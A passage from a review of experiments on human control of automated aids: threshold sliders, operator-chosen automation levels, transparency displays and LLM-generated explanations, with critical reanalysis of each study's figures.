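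Each participant was randomly given a version of the assistant, and its errors depended on that version, which implies that moving the slider didn't change them. If so, people became more willing to accept the assistant because they felt in control, although they had no effect on its behaviour. People who saw the slider, an accuracy figure or some examples did no better at the task, as a group, than those who saw none of these. As in the forecasting study, a designer who judged the control by users' satisfaction would overestimate its value.

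Other tools preview the results of each threshold. *PreCall* (Kinkeldey, Gülenman and colleagues, 2019) describes one for volunteers who build software to protect Wikipedia from vandalism. An existing service, ORES, estimates the probability that each edit is damaging, and the volunteers choose the threshold. One volunteer built a program for Spanish Wikipedia that automatically reversed suspicious edits, but its threshold was too low. Editors soon complained because they could not understand why it had removed their work.

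PreCall has a threshold slider next to a chart of precision, recall and the false-alarm rate. Changing any of these immediately updates the others, along with a picture in which each symbol represents an edit. The symbol's colour shows the model's decision, and its shape shows whether the edit was in fact damaging.

In a worked example, a threshold of 0.3 catches 75% of damaging edits but flags 12% of all edits for a volunteer to check. Kinkeldey and colleagues choose 0.4, which flags 8%, and describe this as keeping the number of flagged edits to a minimum. However, their figures imply that a threshold of 0.5 would flag only about 6% and still catch 57% of damaging edits. The choice of 0.4 is therefore a compromise, and whether it is a good one depends on how much harm a missed edit does compared with the time a volunteer spends checking. Users of the preview have to make that judgement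 themselves. Kinkeldey and colleagues had planned a user study but had not yet run it.

*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) describes a similar control for a model that classifies criminal defendants. The display shows a dot for each defendant. Displays of this kind might be easier to understand than the percentages in the quality-control experiments. Botzer and colleagues cite several studies in which people worked out predictive values more accurately from counts of cases than from probabilities.

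Users who understand a preview still have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) tries to estimate this trade-off without asking for a number. Its program shows a person two possible sets of results from a cancer test, asks which is better, and estimates the person's priorities from a series of such choices. In a pilot study with ten people, the researchers checked each person's estimated priorities against further choices that person made. The study did not use those priorities to set an alert threshold.

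Another approach uses two thresholds. The software decides cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one and sends those in between to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) simulated this approach and found that precision rose quickly with a small amount of human review and then improved little, while recall kept rising as people reviewed more cases. A manager who tracked only precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, might therefore stop adding reviewers when more review would still catch many missed cases.

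### Previews, limits and recommended settings

Of the design ideas these studies support, only previewing the consequences of a threshold setting has been tested directly with people who set the threshold. Botzer and colleagues found that showing predictive values improved results overall but could mislead people when costs mattered most. No group in their experiments saw the expected loss at each threshold setting. That figure would be the most useful preview where the costs are known, though an aid that could calculate it could also set the threshold itself.

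Limiting the range of thresholds users can choose would prevent the worst choices. In each of the two quality-control experiments, Botzer and colleagues excluded three students, typically because they had left the threshold at one end of the scale for a whole batch. Suppose nurses using the hypothetical monitor can set the cut-off only between 0.5 and 2. For an ordinary patient, even the worst setting in that range has a total cost of 326, compared with 950 for a monitor that alerts on every reading. The range still includes 0.54, the best setting for the high-risk surgical patient. But a limit based on the wrong patients could prevent a nurse from making a necessary change. None of these experiments compared a limited range with an unrestricted one.

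The evidence for recommended settings is indirect. Lehto's automatic threshold performed about as well as people's own choices, and Lawrence's automatic model choice did slightly better. In the quality-control task, the middle setting would have done better than the settings chosen by students who had no display. A recommendation that users can override might do better or worse than any of these, depending on when they override it.

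The experiments also don't test the best reason for giving operators control, which is that they may know more than the system, as a nurse may know more than the monitor about a patient's risk. Botzer and colleagues told every student the true fault rate, so no student could have this advantage. On the other hand, the students learned the result of every decision, which nurses often don't. The email task lasted about 10 minutes and the spell-checking study involved half an hour of editing, so they can't show whether people would learn to set a threshold well over several months, or keep raising it as the false alarms became tiresome.

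*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for governing software that coordinates patient care, sets out a procedure that an organisation could use to find a good setting before recommending it. The software starts with a cautious threshold and records what it would have done, without acting. Clinicians who did not write the rules then judge a sample of cases, with extra cases from near the threshold. The person responsible for that type of care chooses a setting and records the reasons. If a measure of alert fatigue later rises too high, the software stops acting and the process starts again.

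The extra cases near the threshold are useful because a small adjustment affects only those. The proposed minimum is a few hundred cases, though according to the proposal no study has validated this number. On the hypothetical monitor, 300 readings would include only about 15 real events, too few to measure misses reliably.

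## Experiments in which operators choose the level of automation

People who set an alert threshold usually moved it in the right direction but not far enough. Choosing a level of automation is harder in one respect, because operators often have to do it while working. In the experiments so far, operators who choose their level do not reliably outperform those with a good fixed level. They seem to understand the situation better than operators whose system changes the level without their input.

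### Choosing a level or having one assigned

In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) first gave 303 undergraduates a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus, ignore distractions and move between tasks. Scores can range from 20 to 80, and the researchers compared roughly the top quarter (56 or more) with the bottom quarter (44 or less). They asked each student how much help they would want in an imaginary detection task from a computer that was right 90% of the time. Low scorers wanted 67.5% on average and high scorers 61.5%.

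In the first experiment, 18 low scorers and 18 high scorers did a real task of this kind. Lines flashed on a screen and tones sounded in headphones, and the students had to pick out the short ones. A short line lasted 125 milliseconds and a long one 250, while the tones lasted 200 or 250. A machine also judged each line and tone, and was right 90% of the time. Students could switch between four levels as often as they liked:

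- **Level 1:** the student decided alone.
- **Level 2:** the student answered, saw the machine's answer, and could then change their own.
- **Level 3:** level 2 applied to the left side and level 4 to the right.
- **Level 4:** the machine answered, and the student had three seconds to veto it.

Hardly anyone used level 3. Low scorers spent 44% of their time at level 4 and 14% at level 1, while high scorers spent 29% at level 4 and 30% at level 1. Thropp and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two groups' choices was not statistically significant.

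In the second experiment, 32 other students from the same pool did the same tasks, with the level fixed at 2 for half of them and at 4 for the other half. The table compares the discriminability (d′) of the two sets of students. The last row is calculated from the machine's accuracy.

| | Lines | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose their level | 1.14 | 2.16 |
| Students with an assigned level | 1.37 | 2.84 |
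| Machine alone | 2.56 | 2.56 |

Thropp and colleagues conclude that people did better when they were assigned a level of automation than when they could choose one. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not randomly assign who got a choice and did not test the difference between the two experiments statistically. The averages for students who could choose also appear to include answers they gave before seeing the machine's, while the other students' averages include only final answers. In addition, students who could choose were able to work without the machine, and did so about a fifth of the time, but nobody in the second experiment had that option.

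The choosers seem to have lost most on lines, where the machine alone scored far better than either group and the best policy was not to intervene. On tones, the students with an assigned level did better with the machine than it would have done alone. Choosers partly recognised this difference, using level 4 more for lines than for tones. They also used it more when they had to judge both at once. But even the students assigned to level 4 averaged only 2.27 across lines and tones, so their vetoes did more harm than good.

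Thropp and colleagues offer three explanations for the results of the students who chose their own level. Managing the levels may have taken attention, the students may not have noticed when they needed more help, or they may have preferred a way of working that was not the most effective. The spread of their choices counts against the first explanation. When they judged both lines and tones, they spent an average of 41% of their time at level 4, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. If every student had used level 4 either constantly or never, the standard deviation would have been about 49 points. Most students therefore probably picked a level and largely kept it, so switching would have distracted them little.

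The best assigned level may also depend on the person. On the single tasks, low scorers rated level 4 as less work than level 2, and high scorers rated it as slightly more work, but these differences were not significant.

### Choosing with practice

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, made a fairer comparison, because the same people used every arrangement. The participants were 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and four had operated industrial processes before. They ran a simulated chemical plant, heating water, filling tanks and mixing a product to the strength customers ordered. They had to keep seven quantities within limits.

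After a day of training, each person ran the plant for 80 minutes a day over four days, with 20 minutes a day under each of four arrangements. In one, they worked by hand. In another, a program suggested corrections and carried out those they approved. In the third, the program ran everything unless they took back a valve or pump. In the fourth, they could hand any of four groups of tasks to the program, but had to automate the earlier stages of the process before the later ones.

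Each run included two changes to a customer's order and two faults. In some faults the automation failed, and in others a pump gradually lost flow with no explicit warning. The table shows how many seconds per minute at least one quantity was outside its limits.

| Arrangement | Minute before an order change | Minute after production restarted | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
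| Program suggests, operator approves | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Operator chooses what to automate | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Program runs everything | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that letting operators choose the level of automation would combine the routine performance of full automation with the fault handling of manual work. They concluded that it achieved only the first. Even so, choice kept more of full automation's benefit than of its drawback. Compared with manual work, it gave 83% of full automation's improvement after an order change and 56% of its added difficulty after a fault.

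Whether operators should choose the level of automation depends on how common and how serious faults are. Compared with letting operators choose, full automation reduced time outside the limits by 0.6 seconds in an ordinary minute but increased it by 4.8 seconds in the minute after a fault. If every second outside the limits is equally bad, full automation is better once faults are more than about eight minutes apart, and in most real plants they are much rarer than that. In those plants, letting operators choose is better only if trouble after a fault does far more harm than routine drift. This is plausible, and it is one of the main reasons to have an operator at all.

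These averages are uncertain. Le Blanc and colleagues reported no significance tests for them. One participant had 23 safety shutdowns in the minutes after 29 faults, so a few people could shift the averages a lot. The scores also cover only the first minute after a fault.

Participants reported the lowest workload with full automation, followed by choice, approval and manual work. They rated choice as the most stable and least complex, although the plant stayed within its limits better under full automation. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the program repeatedly starting and stopping pumps, which they had learned not to do.

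With practice, the average time outside the limits after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, and people were still improving when the experiment ended. In an earlier version, 101 students had about an hour each, and the researchers found no difference between choosing what to automate and approving suggestions. Many of those students lost control of the plant and never regained it, which could have hidden any difference.

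### The operator's choice against the machine's

Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a US Air Force experiment that, unlike these two, included a machine that changed the level itself. Participants supervised several simulated uncrewed aircraft under two arrangements. In one, the level of automation for analysing images depended on how well the participant was doing. In the other, the participant could change it at any time.

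When participants could choose the level of automation, they did slightly better on a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer to analyse images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating work keeps people alert to unexpected events, while managing the level takes time. A designer would have to decide which task matters more.

The levels people chose were closely related to their personality. Highly extraverted participants chose the level at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose the level that required their consent. Wiczorek and Zirk similarly found that people who took more financial risks chose higher thresholds. The chosen level may therefore depend more on the operator's temperament than on how much help the task requires.

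It is also unclear why machine-triggered changes in the level of automation help. In two earlier Air Force experiments, changing the level according to performance produced better results than keeping it fixed. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, then compared performance-based changes with changes on a timer, in two groups totalling 24 people, and found no significant difference in performance. A change of level may help simply by renewing attention, in which case an operator could benefit from switching levels even for a poor reason. But with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for performance-based changes.

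Sauer and colleagues used a simulated industrial process to compare letting operators choose the level of automation with having the machine change it in response to either events or the operator's performance. Main-task performance was not clearly better with any of the three methods, according to Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025). Operators who chose the level managed the system more actively and felt more confident, particularly under stress. Operators reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when their own performance triggered the changes than with either of the other methods. People can feel reprimanded when a machine takes over after they make a mistake. The case for operator choice is therefore stronger against performance-based triggers than against event-based ones.

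### Pilots who could refuse a change

A machine can also propose a change and let the operator decide. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* at the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, with 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a simple simulator, the aviators simultaneously watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks.

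A program estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks under way, without taking measurements from the pilot. When the estimate crossed a limit, the program selected a task to automate or hand back to the pilot. In two of the four 10-minute sessions, it lit up a switch and the pilot decided whether to make the change. In the other two, the program made the change itself, and the pilot could neither refuse nor reverse it. The table shows the average for each pair of sessions.

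| | Pilot decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Radio task score, out of 100 | 69 | 44 |
| Understanding of the situation, from 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Awareness of current readings and states, from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Time spent looking at the fuel task while automated | 13% | 26% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61 | 62 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in workload. Pilots who could choose may have scored higher on the radio task partly because they handed it over more often to the program, which was designed to score about 80% on it. The test of understanding also favoured these pilots, because one question was about which tasks had recently been automated, and that is easier to answer for someone who pressed the switches.

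Vogl and colleagues interpret less time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of greater trust in the program, but the trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. Pilots may also have watched the fuel task more closely in the forced sessions because the program could return it to them at any moment, which would be sensible even if they trusted the program.

The experiment gives good reason to avoid changes in the level of automation that a pilot cannot refuse. It does not show how well pilots choose a level without prompts, or how they would respond to a program that changes the level but lets them reverse it.

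In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the program's workload estimate and limits. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend hiding it during demanding flight. However, pilots with the panel on average multitasked more efficiently (0.80 against 0.63) and predicted what would happen next more accurately (0.63 against 0.29), although they understood the situation slightly less well (0.70 against 0.78). The researchers had reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, and they may have misread the direction of the combined result. Someone should check the analysis before designers hide the panel on this evidence.

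### What the pooled results measure

Johnson combined 35 studies published between 2000 and August 2025. Each study had to test people using automation whose level either the machine or the user could change, compare this with a fixed level or manual work, and report enough numbers to calculate an effect. The effects below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples.

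| Outcome | Improvement (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | wider than the others |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety, including awareness and recovery from failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

An effect size of 0.35 means that an average person with changeable automation would do better than about 64% of people without it. Changes triggered by the operator's state, such as signs of overload, helped most, and changes triggered by poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits.

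These figures mostly measure changes triggered by a machine, so they are weak evidence for giving operators the choice. They also combine comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work, so part of the benefit may come from having automation at all. The three stated intervals are equally wide, which would be unlikely if different numbers of studies had measured each outcome, so it is safer to treat them as approximate.

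There is much less evidence about skills. Only two of the studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between changeable and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after changeable automation, perhaps because people had practised the critical parts less.

The Army laboratory's earlier review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), shows how little testing there has been in aviation. The reviewers started with 2,555 search results from the previous decade and had 133 articles left after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. Most of these were reviews or design proposals, and only 13 had used adaptive automation. The review makes ten recommendations, including that automation should respond to the pilot's mental state and that pilots should be able to customise the system and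 intervene at any time. The reviewers used their own judgement to condense these from 40 suggestions in the 13 articles, so they are design ideas rather than a measure of what works.

### Why the results differ

Letting operators choose the level of automation can help only if the best level varies and they can tell when it does. In the line-and-tone experiment, each task stayed equally difficult, so a designer could have found the best level in advance and the students' choices could add little. Operators in the chemical plant experiment had more reason to change levels, but some faults came without a warning. Neither group had the kind of private knowledge that a nurse may have about a patient.

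The effort of managing levels also depends on the number of settings and how they fit together. In other Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants first assigned tasks to aircraft and then planned the routes. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a heavier workload had similar results, and the researchers suggest that people lose track of what the machine is doing when levels are mixed. Operators who can set every task separately can easily create such a mixture. The chemical plant rule that people had to automate earlier stages first limited their choices but may have prevented some confusion.

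A better interface can make control take less effort. In a small Air Force test, operators used a stick and throttle to draw an aircraft's future path on a map, usually in less than a minute. The researchers estimated that this would typically take 90% less attention than flying the path by hand. An intermediate level of automation that is this quick to use may be worth choosing even when the operator is busy.

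People's ability to judge their own needs is harder to improve. Participants who could choose in the line-and-tone experiment sought more help with the harder task, so they had some insight. But in the Air Force experiment, personality also affected choices. Choosing how much explanation to see may have similar limits. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that choosing did not make people more accurate than a fixed setting did. Feedback about results at each level might help operators choose, but these experiments did not test it. Most of them lasted hours rather than weeks, so they cannot show whether operators would eventually learn which level suits them.

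In the chemical plant experiment, operators who chose the level of automation had 0.8 seconds of trouble in an ordinary minute and 11.9 after a fault. An operator who left everything automatic and took over as soon as something failed might have had only 0.2 and about 5.8. Operators have less reason to watch a task they have handed over, so they may notice a fault late. A reliable fault alert might therefore improve their results more than adding further levels of automation would.

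## Experiments on explanation displays and on choosing how much to see

Letting users adjust an explanation display seems safe because, unlike the level of automation, the display does not affect what the machine does. In experiments, fuller explanations have usually helped people accept good advice but have done much less to help them catch bad advice. People who choose how much to see have not been more accurate than people with a fixed display.

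### Goals, reasons and predictions

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report, set out a common scheme for deciding what to display. The scheme borrows from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. It has three matching levels of information about the machine, which the table illustrates with a hypothetical bedside monitor that suggests treatment.

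| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and proposed action | The monitor aims to keep oxygen saturation above 92% and suggests more oxygen |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | Saturation has fallen for ten minutes, and the sensor signal is good |
| 3 | What it predicts, and how uncertain the prediction is | Saturation should recover within five minutes, with a 20% chance that it won't |

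In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before, but a display can leave out a level. For example, a nurse in a hurry might need only the suggestion and the predicted result.

More detail can raise an operator's trust in an aid, but should lower it if the display reveals that the aid is unreliable. Chen and colleagues also expected extra information to increase the operator's workload, partly offset when the machine does calculations that the operator would otherwise do.

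### One screen at two levels of detail

A research group at the University of Western Australia has tested explanation displays in a series of experiments with the same task. A student sees a map with two uncrewed vehicles and picks one for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower is better. Percentages show how much each score matters for the mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its route. A program called the Recommender makes the same calculation and proposes a vehicle, and the student accepts or rejects the proposal.

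At low detail, the student gets the proposal and a table with taller rows for the scores that matter more. At high detail, the table also marks which vehicle the program rates better on each score. Bar charts show the program's final scores, with a symbol and a number above each bar for every condition it took into account.

Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 has a travel-time score of 20 and vehicle 2 a score of 24, but traffic on vehicle 1's route raises its score to 28, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. If the program leaves out the traffic, it will propose vehicle 1. At low detail, the student has to notice the traffic symbol on the map and do the sum. At high detail, vehicle 1's bar still shows 20 and has no traffic symbol above it, so the student can find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

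The high-detail screen adds the program's working but no new information about the vehicles or their routes. Seeing the working can save the student from repeating the calculations and gives them a place to look for mistakes. Because the screen adds reasons and predictions together, these experiments can't show which matters more.

### Choosing how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues used this task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). They reasoned that people who ask for an explanation probably value it, so they may read it more carefully than people who get it without asking. In both experiments, the Recommender was right on 80% of missions, and each student completed 50 missions at low detail, 50 at high detail and 50 with a choice of detail.

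In the first experiment, students studied each mission for six seconds without advice and rated its difficulty. They then chose a level of detail, saw the advice, and had 24 seconds to decide. In the second, the missions that offered a choice started at low detail, and students could click for more at any time within the 30-second limit.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
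| Share of missions on which they chose high detail | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

Participants' habits varied widely, which the averages don't show. More than a third of the students in the second experiment either never chose high detail or always did, so they effectively picked a fixed display.

Students in the first experiment chose high detail for missions that looked harder. They rated the difficulty of those missions at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for missions on which they chose low detail. The stakes did not significantly affect their choice. Students chose high detail on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, although a mistake on a high-risk mission took more from their cash bonus. Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the bonus was too small to matter, because the same kind of incentive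 had made people check advice more in an earlier study.

Students were no more accurate when they could choose the level of detail than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they accepted correct advice 88% of the time at low detail, 92% at high detail and 91% when they could choose. Neither their rejection of wrong advice nor their d′, which here measures how well they told right advice from wrong, differed significantly between the three conditions. When they could choose, students opened the extra detail on only 39% of missions but still got most of the small gain in accepting correct advice. They may therefore have opened it where it was useful, but a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

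Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview had reduced the value of the explanation, and that mixing low- and high-detail missions had stopped students from developing a way to use it, so they removed both from the second experiment. High detail then led to faster correct decisions than low detail. Students again accepted more correct advice with high detail or a choice of detail than with low detail, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. The overall comparison of d′ fell just short of statistical significance.

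Practice seemed to affect whether more detail helped students tell right advice from wrong. In their first 50 missions, students with high detail did no better at this than those with low detail, but in their last 50 they did better. Those who could choose the level of detail in their last 50 missions did not differ significantly from either group.

Having a choice raised workload in the first experiment. Students had to press a button to confirm the level of detail even when it was fixed, so the extra effort probably came from deciding. Workload did not differ significantly in the second experiment, where students could ignore the choice and continue at low detail. This suggests that an optional choice is a better design than a compulsory one, though the two experiments also measured workload differently. Students in the second experiment trusted the program more with a choice than with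 fixed low detail, but no more than with fixed high detail.

These experiments could have missed a small advantage of letting people choose how much detail to see. The researchers planned to include enough students to detect a difference between low and high detail, but most people who could choose saw a mixture of the two, which should produce a smaller difference.

There is also reason to expect little benefit from letting students choose when to see the explanation. They can use a mission's apparent difficulty to judge how hard it would be to decide alone, but not whether the program has made a mistake. A student who skips the explanation on an easy-looking mission may accept an error that the bar chart would have revealed. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on their own past performance. This might improve their choices,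 but it would not help them detect a mistake on an easy mission.

An earlier study seems more favourable to explanations on request. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, let some people ask for information and made others step through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, those who could ask chose high detail on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the system more than the others, and were about as accurate. Much of the gain in speed may have come from skipping screens, since stepping through every one is slow. The comparison supports letting people skip an explanation that takes time to read, but doesn't show that choosing is better than having the whole explanation in view.

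### Why explanations increase agreement

Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of the group's experiments, including these two, to compare fixed low detail with fixed high detail. On average, high detail improved d′, sped up correct decisions, reduced workload and increased trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with the program. They accepted more correct advice but did not reject significantly more wrong advice.

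One of the six shows clearly how this happens. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw its confidence level. The table covers the 64 who did not, and its third row is calculated from the first two.

| | Low detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|
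| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| All decisions correct | about 82% | about 86.5% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

High detail was clearly better overall, preventing about 47 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. However, about 45 of those were rejections of good advice, and only two or three were acceptances of bad advice. An organisation that keeps a person in charge mainly to catch the machine's errors would therefore benefit little from high detail.

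Low-detail advice may not have helped. The same students had been right 84% of the time in practice missions without aid. They had only 20 of those missions, so the comparison is rough.

The explanation had little net effect on how often students rejected wrong advice. It made them better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18) but also more inclined to agree. By the usual signal-detection formulas, the improvement in d′ alone would have raised the rejection of wrong advice by about six percentage points, but the increased tendency to agree offset about five of those points.

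An explanation makes people accept more wrong advice when it increases their agreement with the advice more than their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given more detail rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling it from the right advice.

One likely cause is that people treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. If a program overlooks traffic, its bar chart will leave out traffic too, but will look as neat as a correct one. A student who reads the chart as a summary of the facts will think it supports the advice, because the same calculation produced both. The chart helps students find the error only if they compare it with the map.

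People may make that comparison more often when they expect mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, from the same research group, students knew before each set of missions how reliable the Recommender was. Tatasciore and colleagues report that high detail helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. If this holds more widely, explanations will be least helpful for catching errors in aids that rarely make them.

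Whether a stronger tendency to agree is a fault depends on how often the adviser is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice. A person who can't tell whether a particular piece of advice is right should then accept it if the adviser is right 75% of the time. Under the same assumption, the students in the table agreed too little even at high detail. Their tendency to agree at high detail would have been about right if accepting wrong advice were 1.25 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. If it were ten times as bad, as a missed emergency might be, their tendency to agree would have been far too strong.

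### Evidence from other displays

Other research groups have found that fuller displays help people both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three US military research programmes that used the three-level scheme. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, students reviewed a program's plans for uncrewed vehicles. They were best at accepting the right plans and rejecting the wrong ones when the display included all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate information about uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display, but decisions took longer.

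The same review describes an experiment in which an explanation stopped helping when it included the age of the information behind it. Participants guided a convoy while a program called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. One group got only the suggestion, a second also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third got the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. Participants had no information of their own about the suggested route.

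People who got the reason alone accepted fewer suggestions uncritically and chose better routes, without reporting more work. People who also got the age of the information did about as badly as those who got no reason. The review attributes this to the age being ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or got worse, so people had more to interpret but no clearer idea of what to do. Converting the age into a probability that the fog was still there might have avoided the problem.

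In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency did worse when given reasons, while the others were less affected. This is an argument for adjusting the amount of explanation to the operator, but complacent operators may not be the best people to choose that amount themselves.

Explanation displays have a favourable effect on average across studies. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large improvement in accuracy, a medium improvement in speed and greater dependence on the automation. Average accuracy can rise even if people catch no more errors, because most advice in these experiments is correct and people can gain a lot just by accepting more of it. Studies should therefore report results for correct and incorrect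 advice separately. Most participants in the Australian experiments were novices, though studies of professionals, including nuclear plant operators, have generally favoured fuller displays too.

### Showing how confident the aid is

The aid's confidence might be a better guide than apparent difficulty to when an explanation needs checking. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the other 67 students in their 2024 study. Next to each proposal, these students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the Recommender was right that often.

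On average, the labels made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Yet the students clearly used them:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |

Students agreed more with advice labelled as high confidence, whether it was right or wrong. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not differ significantly between the labels. The detailed display improved that ability, but by no more than it did for students who saw no labels. The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt students to examine the bar charts more closely, but students seem to have used it mainly as a reason to disagree.

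The labels could help even a perfect user only slightly. A person with a d′ of 2 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad could make about 87.3% of decisions correctly knowing only that the adviser is right 75% of the time. The two labels would raise this to about 88.8%. To get this gain, the person would have to reject 79% of wrong advice with the lower label and only 46% with the higher one. The students adjusted in the right direction but only about a third as far as they should have, much like the students who set alert thresholds with a slider.

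Labels are more useful when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with in-flight icing. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. Some rejected all low-confidence advice. This was a good rule with that aid, although a quarter of the rejected advice was right. The same rule would have worked poorly for the Australian students, because the less confident advice they received was still right more often than not.

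### Explanations without a recommendation

Leaving out a recommendation is another way to stop people deferring to it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the same kind of vehicle task with no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount. The medium display showed the program's final scores, and the high display also showed how it had calculated them. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one.

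Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. The extra information significantly improved accuracy when it came with a recommendation, but not when it came alone. The researchers had predicted the opposite. However, the difference between these two effects was not itself significant, so the experiment does not establish that explanations help only when they come with a recommendation.

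Some evidence suggested that people examine information more carefully when they have to decide for themselves. After each mission, students given extra information said whether it had been accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant but too small to justify giving up a four-point gain in accuracy.

These figures may overstate how well people check a display in ordinary use, because students knew the question was coming and no group saw the extra information without being asked it. Asking operators to confirm that the aid's information is correct might be a simple way to make them check it, but it would add a task to every decision.

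Correct decisions took longest with the medium display, averaging 19.9 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds with the high display and 14.2 seconds with no extra information. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the high display's speed advantage over the medium one to its simple symbols. The high display also made checking easier, because students could compare each step with the map instead of redoing the whole calculation, as the medium display required.

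### Explanations written by AI models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant change. The vehicle experiments showed a similar pattern, although their explanations were charts instead of text.

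Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance exam. They wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but too little to solve most of the problems. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer.

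| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a stronger conclusion than the table supports. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60%, the same as with arguments on both sides. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the difference between 54% and 47% amounts to roughly seven answers and could easily be chance.

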